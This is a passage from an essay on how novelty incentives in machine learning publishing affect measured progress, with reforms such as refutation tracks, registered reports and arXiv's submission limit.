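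Developers' own data suggest the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Much of the improvement came after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because of improvements in reinforcement learning.

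Even the low estimates show that AI as a whole has not stood still as text retrieval did in the 2000s. They don't refute the fourth step of the critics' argument, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been under a different reward. Much of this progress also took place outside the publishing system that the critics complain about. When METR examined research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company that keeps a technique secret gets no credit from reviewers for naming it. It benefits if the technique makes the model better or cheaper, whether the technique is new or thirty years old, much as contestants in the Netflix Prize did.

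Rapid progress at such companies is therefore compatible with the critics' view and might even support it. But the companies also built on published work, above all the Transformer, which came out of the ordinary system of named methods and conference papers. Critics who cite AI's successes as evidence for other incentives also have to account for the main idea having come from that system.

### Which changes produced the gains

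In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular changes. They trained small models, removing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. They also compared how Transformers and LSTMs, the older kind of network, improved with scale. The table shows their estimate for 2023 compute budgets. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

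| Change | Efficiency gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The Transformer's share is so large because its advantage grows with compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as aC⁻ᵖ for an LSTM and bC⁻ᑫ for a Transformer, where *C* is the compute and *q* is larger than *p*. An LSTM that is to match a Transformer trained with compute *C* needs more compute by a factor of

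(a/b)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1)

If *q* is a quarter larger than *p*, this factor roughly triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. A developer who adopted the Transformer and then bought more computers would seem to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything else.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. An outdated baseline can make progress look faster across a whole field, as it does in a single paper.

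The smaller changes in the table include many of the named activation functions, normalizations and position encodings of recent years. Their benefits also overlap. At small scale, multiplying the separately measured gains of all the tested changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining the changes gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Two changes may both steady training, for example, so a model with one benefits little from the other. Published improvements may therefore fail to add up even if each paper's gain was real when measured alone.

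The second row of the table is the most relevant to the argument about novelty because the gain came from measuring an existing method more carefully. In 2020 a group led by Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, proposed a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a larger model and more data. The rule gave too little to data, partly because the group had fitted it to small models and left some parameters out of the count. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, changed no part of the network, yet by this estimate it contributed more than all the smaller changes together. The estimate assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which is uncertain for many models.

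### Replies to the estimate

The table's weak point is extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they projected the results to budgets many thousands of times as large. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic, though he finds the main idea persuasive. The earlier statistical study credited the Transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might shrink the LSTM's disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Unequal tuning could therefore explain part of the largest advance in the table, although they did tune learning rates for both architectures.

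The research organisation Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the table understates how concentrated the gains are in a few ideas. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts layers as a fixed twofold gain, but other studies have found 7-fold and 20-fold gains that keep growing with compute. The twofold gain accounts for most of the 2.6 in the table's last row, which covers small changes, and leaves a factor of about 1.3 for the other changes in that row.

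Others think the main source of progress was data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient on a set of ten benchmarks, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, an essay by Beren Millidge, comes to a similar conclusion without such an experiment. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Its main benefit may have been to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't detect. Careful data filtering may also help small models more than large ones.

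These analyses differ on what mattered most, but none attributes much progress to the many small architectural changes. This fits the Transformer studies, where most changes didn't help. The field could therefore have done without many of the papers, but this evidence doesn't show how much better their authors could have spent the time.

### Whether redundancy is worth its cost

Defenders of the present system can reply that some waste is unavoidable, and even useful, because rediscovery provides a kind of confirmation. If a team working on Tetris and an automated search at Google independently arrive at x·σ(x), that is better evidence for the function than either result alone. But the second name makes this confirmation harder to see, since readers can combine the evidence only if they know that SiLU and Swish are the same function.

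Names also help ideas spread. People can search for "Swish" or ask a colleague about it, which is difficult with an unnamed formula in a paper about something else. In a field as crowded as the ones Chu and Evans describe, an old idea may get tried only because it has a memorable name. This is a good reason to name an unnamed technique, but a weak reason to rename one unless its first name attracted no attention, as with Schmidt's network.

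The best argument for redundancy is that nobody can tell in advance which variant will succeed. If one new architecture produced most of a 3,360-fold gain, that gain could outweigh many failures. Rewarding new methods encourages people to keep trying, and a committee that funded only careful improvements to the LSTM might have missed the Transformer.

This justifies trying many variants, but the field still has to find out which ones work. Suppose that only one of 1,000 proposed changes is good, and that a first test passes a worthless change 5 per cent of the time and the good one 80 per cent of the time. About 50 worthless changes will pass, so a change that passes has less than a 2 per cent chance of being the good one. If other researchers retest the changes that passed, and then retest those that pass again, they run about 54 extra tests, or 5 per cent more work. On average, 0.12 worthless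 changes remain, while the good one has a 51 per cent chance of remaining, so a change that passes all three tests is about four times as likely to be good as worthless.

Real retests would be less effective than this. Retesting against the same weak baseline would repeat the original error, so the retests would need a properly tuned baseline. A change whose benefit grows with compute might also fail the first small test. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms could even harm performance at small scale and improve it at large scale. Forethought adds that such advances become obvious once compute is plentiful, because even a badly built Transformer would now beat a well-tuned LSTM. If that is right, large developers will eventually notice the most important ideas despite the poor comparisons in the literature. Smaller groups, and fields without such budgets, depend much more on the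 tests that the priority rule discourages.

There is good evidence that published gains overstate progress and that some fields made none for years. Novelty pressure probably also slows actual progress somewhat, since a second round of testing would take little work compared with what it could save. The size of the effect is unknown, and it may be small for the largest AI developers.

### Data that would measure the cost

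The easiest quantity to measure is the share of published gains that holds up under a fair comparison. Researchers could draw papers at random from a conference, tune each baseline with as much effort as the new method, and report how much of the gain remains. Random sampling would avoid the bias toward fields with a bad reputation, and repeating this every few years would show whether the problem is growing. Authors could help by reporting how much compute they spent tuning each method and how many variants they tried.

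Measuring the harm from renaming requires different data, such as how long it takes somebody to connect a renamed method with its predecessor and how much work researchers duplicate in the meantime. Huang, for instance, said he learned of Schmidt's network eight years after first presenting the extreme learning machine.

For language models, Ho suggests repeating the ablation experiments with more compute and measuring progress in the later stages of training, which existing estimates mostly miss. Companies hold much of the necessary information. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks these companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. He is interested in whether AI could rapidly improve itself, but the same data would show how many of the techniques that helped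 first appeared in ordinary papers.

None of this would settle the fourth step, which requires comparing different rewards. Conferences introduced replication tracks at different times, so researchers could check whether the best absolute scores in a field rose faster after the change than in similar fields without it. However, the fields that adopt such tracks may already have been improving.

Armstrong and colleagues built a public database, EvaluatIR, to make such long-term comparisons possible in text retrieval. They expected resistance because few new methods were competitive with the established systems in the database, and authors who used it honestly would risk rejection.

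## Proposals to reward baselines, replication and refutation

A public database of honest comparisons is of little use if authors risk rejection by using it. Most reformers therefore want to change what journals and conferences accept. Others want fewer papers, so that reviewers have time to check each one. The table shows how far each reform deals with renaming, unequal tuning and the number of papers.

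| Reform | Status | Renaming | Unequal tuning | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A journal that doesn't require novelty | Running | Weakens the motive | Reviewers can object | No |
| No need for record scores (ICLR) | In force for 2026 | Leaves a gap for preprints | Reviewers can object | No |
| Papers on methods that failed | Workshops, a NeurIPS label | No | Partly | Adds papers |
| A conference track for refutations | Proposed in 2025 | Only with further evidence | Yes | No |
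| Peer review before the experiments | Workshops | No | Yes | No |
| Replication challenges and badges | Running | No | Partly | No |
| Credit for datasets and software | Running | No | Through shared baselines | No |
| ICML's rule on thinly sliced papers | In force for 2026 | Authors' own variations only | No | Yes |
| arXiv's monthly limit | In force since October 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Points for reviewing | Proposed in 2026 | No | No | Yes |

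### Accepting papers without a new method

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022, has made the most direct change. Its reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. They don't have to predict how important the work will become. An author who recognises a known technique in a draft can say so and still publish, which weakens the motive for renaming it. The evidence criterion also covers baselines, because a claim to beat an older method needs a fair comparison.

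Authors could game the first question by claiming very little. A paper that claims only to have scored 74 on one dataset is easy to support, so only the second question gives reviewers grounds to reject it, and their answer still depends partly on taste. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Andreas Kirsch tried to replicate a paper on choosing training data and found that part of it did not hold up. He chose TMLR because it explicitly invites such studies, but had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted his paper. TMLR also gives replications a special certificate. The main objection is that researchers much prefer conferences, so a TMLR paper may do less for a career.

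Conferences have made partial progress. Under ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. In one of the guide's two sample reviews, the reviewer asks whether a theorem had already appeared in an earlier paper. In the other, the reviewer suspects that the authors did not tune a rival method for two of the tests, and objects that they gave every method the same step size. Reviewers who follow these examples will look for both repackaging and unequal tuning. ICLR also lets authors revise their papers during the discussion, so a reviewer can ask for a better baseline and see the result before the decision, which NeurIPS's rules prevent.

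The same guide doesn't require authors to compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with papers available only as preprints, and reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking such comparisons. ICLR encourages authors to cite preprints they know of, but it is hard to prove that an author knew of one. The rule is fair to newcomers, who can't read tens of thousands of preprints a month. But read literally, it might have excused the inventor of a new optimizer from comparing it with Muon, one of the strongest rivals, because Muon first appeared in a code repository.

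ICLR accepted Wen and colleagues' optimizer benchmark, but the conference still asks for new knowledge in its 2026 guide and keeps novelty as a review criterion in its 2027 rules.

### Publishing methods that failed

In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that venues should publish some methods that don't beat their rivals. They define a negative result as an experiment that fails to reject the field's usual null hypothesis, that a proposed method is not significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. The result may concern a new method that brings no gain or an established method that does worse than expected. Papers of the second kind are already easier to publish. One from 1994 showed that the training signal in recurrent networks fades over long sequences, and the LSTM, published three years later, was designed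 to fix that.

When failures go unpublished, other groups waste time and computing power on the same experiments. Karl and colleagues suggest eight remedies, including special tracks, funding for replications and sections on failed attempts in ordinary papers. In their most ambitious proposal, authors first submit the method and experimental design without results. Reviewers make an initial decision, then check the full paper for soundness once the authors have added the results. Strong results could no longer sway the first decision, but without them reviewers might give even more weight to whether the idea is new.

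Researchers have tried some of these proposals on a small scale. NeurIPS has hosted a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" and offers authors a "negative results" label. Another workshop covers negative results in language processing. A journal for negative results in machine learning and language processing had been largely inactive for several years by 2024.

The main objection is that a method may fail because researchers tuned it badly or made a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that lucky settings can also produce a success, so reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. They are right, but a success that holds up over repeated runs shows that a method can work, while a failure, like HybridNorm's in the larger Transformer, shows only that it didn't work with the settings tried.

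Failures are also easy to produce on demand, so Karl and colleagues want reviewers to favour surprising ones with a good explanation, which brings back a form of novelty. They also warn that rewarding authors for a section on failed attempts could lead to "fake failures". Researchers may not want to share real failures, either. In an economic model that Karl and colleagues cite, competitors prefer to publish their failures only if the competition isn't too fierce.

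### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate track at conferences such as NeurIPS for papers that challenge published work. They say the largest conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction to it. Under their plan, a conference would review each critique, let the criticised authors respond, and link an accepted critique to the original paper. Reviewers would judge whether the critique was correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The track would probably start with a pilot.

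One of their examples is the optimizer Sophia. Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors, found that the Sophia paper had compared the optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. He reported this only on Twitter, and later said the research community would not value a publication about it. Anyone who missed the post had to wait until 2025, when Wen and colleagues examined Sophia's baseline as part of a much larger study.

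Two other examples concern papers that won outstanding paper awards at ICML. The 2022 paper claimed that training on a condensed dataset could protect people's privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and did worse than a standard one. The 2023 paper presented D-Adaptation, a way to train without choosing a learning rate. Francesco Orabona argued that its core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. Orabona is also one of the people proposing the track, and his co-authors wrote several other critiques on the list, so the selection isn't neutral.

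Critics already have some outlets, but these attract less attention. The journal *Distill* published a reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. The reply has 2 per cent as many citations as the paper. The paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as vectors, has nearly 14,000 citations, yet its second author has publicly said that the other author's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this history together from comments on several websites.

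Opponents can point out that the main conferences already accept important refutations. One of these, a 2021 study that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning, won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that less famous critiques are often reviewed by people who don't care about the original paper or who are connected to its authors.

Critiques can also be wrong. The first version of one refutation claimed that a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, but its authors later found errors in their experiments and revised the claim. A critic who wants a striking refutation also has a reason to leave the criticised method untuned, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. The best safeguard is the original authors' right to reply. The emphasis on significance also gives critics a reason to attack famous papers, but the 18 neural recommenders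 that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined made a stronger case together than most would have made alone.

### The dispute over RHO-Loss and Rho-1

The proposed track would be much less useful against renaming, because Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to reject submissions that only challenge who deserves credit. This would exclude one of the disputes they cite, over RHO-Loss and Rho-1.

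RHO-Loss, from 2022, and Rho-1, from 2024, both save training effort by concentrating on material that a model can still learn from. They use the same kind of score:

score = loss under the model in training − loss under a reference model

A high loss may only mean that the text is unpredictable. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 6 on a random serial number and 4 on a chemical formula, while the reference model has losses of 5.8 and 1. Subtracting the reference losses gives scores of 0.2 and 3, so training concentrates on the formula. RHO-Loss scores whole training examples using a reference model trained on held-out data, while Rho-1 scores individual tokens using one trained on carefully chosen text.

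NeurIPS made the Rho-1 paper a runner-up for its best-paper award in 2024. That December Kirsch, who had helped develop RHO-Loss, posted a public comment headed "Important Prior Work Attribution" on the paper's review page. The shared formula supports his case that the earlier work deserves prominent credit. But scoring single tokens is a real change for language models, so Rho-1 is better described as a variation than as an exact renaming. A controlled comparison between the two kinds of selection could show how much the change adds.

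Under the proposed rules, a comment like Kirsch's would probably have to include such a comparison to become a paper. Orabona's critique of D-Adaptation might qualify as it stands, because he also says the older algorithms had better guarantees. This requirement would keep out petty quarrels but leave most cases of renaming to public comments, which Schaeffer and colleagues themselves consider too easy to overlook.

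Kirsch's own work has also been criticized. As a sample submission for the track, Schaeffer and two colleagues critiqued a paper Kirsch co-wrote on min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next token. They concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim.

### Reviewing the plan before the results

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the early 2010s, when many well-known findings failed to replicate. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67 per cent admitted to selective reporting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends several of the reforms that followed. One is the *registered report*, in which authors submit their question and methods before they run any experiments. If the reviewers accept the plan, the journal publishes the results whatever they are.

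For machine learning, the plan could name the baseline, the range of settings for each method and the number of runs. Authors who intended to give their own method 20 attempts and the baseline only one would then have to say so in advance. Bell and Kampman also suggest reporting results for every reasonable combination of settings, instead of only the best. Readers could then see whether the new method performs better in general or only with one carefully chosen combination.

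The usual objection to preregistration is that tuning is exploratory, so researchers can't know in advance what they will need to try. Bell and Kampman answer that the plan can specify the search procedure instead of the settings, and that authors can do exploratory work first as long as they label it. Several major conferences have held workshops for preregistered papers, but according to Karl and colleagues the practice has not caught on, partly because the field moves fast. The priority rule is another difficulty, because authors who submit a plan reveal their idea before they have results to publish. Cheating would also be easy, because a small experiment may take only an afternoon and a reviewer can't tell whether the authors ran it before they wrote the plan.

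*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci and Mbaka, 2026) proposes a more radical version for software engineering. ICSE, one of that field's main conferences, would stop publishing papers in which the same people propose an idea and test it. Authors would instead submit a proposal with a detailed plan for testing it. The following year anyone, including the proposers, could submit a short report on the results. Both would appear in the main programme, so testers would get papers of their own. This would answer the worry that dividing the work between inventors and testers fails because nobody wants to test.

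Massacci and Mbaka base their case on comments from a survey of software engineers, and nobody has tried the full scheme. They expect most ideas to disappoint when someone other than the inventor tests them. Independent testers have less reason to favour the new method, though they may be less skilled at tuning it. They might also write a dozen reports on a fashionable proposal and none on a dull one. The scheme would do little about renaming, because reviewers would judge proposals largely on novelty and might miss an old idea as easily as they do now.

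### Replication challenges, badges and citable software

Joelle Pineau and colleagues organised a challenge in which participants tried to reproduce papers submitted to ICLR 2018. The challenge has since become a regular event with its own conference. A related series of workshops in 2020 invited authors to correct their own earlier papers.

Replication can't detect an exact renaming, since a renamed method works just as well as the original. It can also miss a weak baseline, because rerunning a paper's code reproduces the baseline's poor settings and so the reported gain. Bell and Kampman therefore distinguish between reproducing a result and testing a conclusion by independent methods. They suggest that replicators work from the published paper alone, without its code, as a large group of psychology laboratories did in the Many Labs project. This takes more work, and a failed replication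 may only mean that the paper left out a detail.

Badges are an easier incentive to offer. A journal prints a symbol on papers that meet a standard, such as making their data public. Bell and Kampman cite a journal where the share of papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 per cent after it introduced badges. The effect might be smaller in machine learning, where public data and code are already common. But recommender researchers often released code for their new method and none for the baselines. A badge for publishing the baseline's code, with a record of how the authors tuned it, would address this gap more directly.

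Authors can earn a badge with an incomplete or temporary release. One respondent in the survey that Massacci and Mbaka used complained that some researchers remove files from their public repositories after publication. Editors could require a permanent archive, but they would still have to check that the code runs.

Other reforms give researchers credit for sharing datasets, benchmarks and software. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because, according to its organisers, researchers had too little incentive to publish such work at the conference. The *Journal of Open Source Software* publishes papers that users of a program can cite, and it names the editor and reviewers of each one. *FairSense-AgentiX* (Narayanan, Sekhon and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a program for analysing fairness and other risks in AI.

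A well-tuned baseline could earn credit in the same way if someone published it as a package. But these outlets mostly reward whoever creates and names a dataset or program. Someone who later finds a bad default in a widely used library may help thousands of users but have nothing to publish. Authors may also propose new benchmarks when existing ones would do, which would shift novelty pressure from methods to datasets without reducing it.

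### Thinly sliced papers at ICML

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, introduced a rule against "thinly sliced contributions", which they define as submitting a large number of papers "with small variations on the same theme". They say generative AI has increased the burden on reviewers.

The rule treats all of an author's submissions to the conference as prior work. If two are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must give the reviewers anonymous copies. A reviewer can then ask whether the second paper adds enough. The chairs may reject the offending papers without review, or reject every submission by any of their authors. A group leader, or a student who shared a paper with the offender, can therefore lose all of their papers over a violation they did not know about.

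This rule mainly targets the volume of submissions, but it also addresses one kind of repackaging, in which authors present small variations on their own idea as separate methods. It doesn't address methods renamed from other people's work. Authors can still spread the variations over several conferences or claim that two papers are unrelated. Chairs, unlike reviewers, can see authors' names and could check that claim, but with more than 24,000 submissions they would need software. The chairs announced the rule before the conference, so their account contains no evidence of its effect.

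### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who turn one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors took up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time.

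Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. Submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to tell whether the limit slowed this growth. The limit may also have spared the moderators some work even if the total kept rising.

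The limit is easy to avoid because it applies to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can have different members submit. Three co-authors can send in six papers a month between them. Zhong (2026) argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that even a strict limit on authorship might not help much. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific person was an author of 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven, and the hundredth most prolific first author had only three. Zhong suspects that research groups would respond to a limit by leaving minor contributors off the author list rather than submitting fewer papers.

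Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, and notes that rejected papers count towards it. The limit could also reduce complementary contributions such as replications, because a researcher allowed two submissions a month may choose to submit a new method instead.

An earlier arXiv rule more clearly hinders people trying to expose renamed techniques. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. A survey like Kunc and Kléma's list of 400 activation functions, which helps people find old methods under new names, would now need a journal or conference to accept it before it could appear on arXiv.

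### Points for reviewers

Zhong proposes a currency for reviewing that researchers could use at several conferences. In his example, a review earns 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. Researchers could spend 5 points to decline a reviewing duty, 50 to request an extra expert on a disputed paper, or 100 to register for free. Submitting a paper would require a deposit of perhaps 10 points, which the conference would return if the paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt.

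With these point values, which Zhong gives only as an illustration, a hopeless submission would use up the points earned from ten reviews. This would discourage authors from sending the same weak paper to one conference after another. IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charges $100 for each paper after an author's first, for a similar purpose. Points are fairer than fees to researchers without rich employers, who can earn points by reviewing.

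To prevent cheating, Zhong would ban the sale or transfer of points, limit how many reviews a person can do for credit, require more points for repeated requests and let other reviewers vote to penalise bad work. Someone could still use a language model to write passable reviews for points. Opponents also fear bureaucracy and personal grudges in the voting. Zhong admits that he has no experimental results and suggests that conferences begin with rewards they already offer.

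The scheme would reduce the number of submissions and might make reviews more careful, but it would not change reviewers' preferences. Authors would lose their deposit of points if all their scores were low, even if reviewers gave those scores because they found a replication dull. Conferences could also award points to reviewers who find an earlier version of a supposedly new method or rerun a baseline, which busy reviewers now have little reason to do.

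### Testing the reforms

Most of these proposals rest on argument and anecdote, and reviewers do not seem to insist on more. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 papers from the two conferences' sections for opinion papers. Three quarters proposed changes to an existing practice, such as a benchmark or a way of evaluating models. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with how closely a paper's argument was tied to data, experiments or other concrete material. Only one of the 191 papers stated explicitly what observation would count against its argument. A language model classified the papers, and a person who labelled them independently agreed with it on the type of claim in 81 per cent of cases. The sample excludes papers withdrawn after rejection.

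In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some papers to two independent committees to see how often they agreed. A conference could repeat this with one committee using TMLR's two questions and the other using the normal form. Zhong argues that conferences can't rewind history to compare two sets of rules, but this experiment would come close. If the first committee accepted more replications and well-tuned comparisons, that would show that the wording of the form affects decisions. The experiment would require a second set of reviews for each paper in the sample. It would measure only how reviewers respond, since authors might need several years to trust the new rules enough to write different papers.
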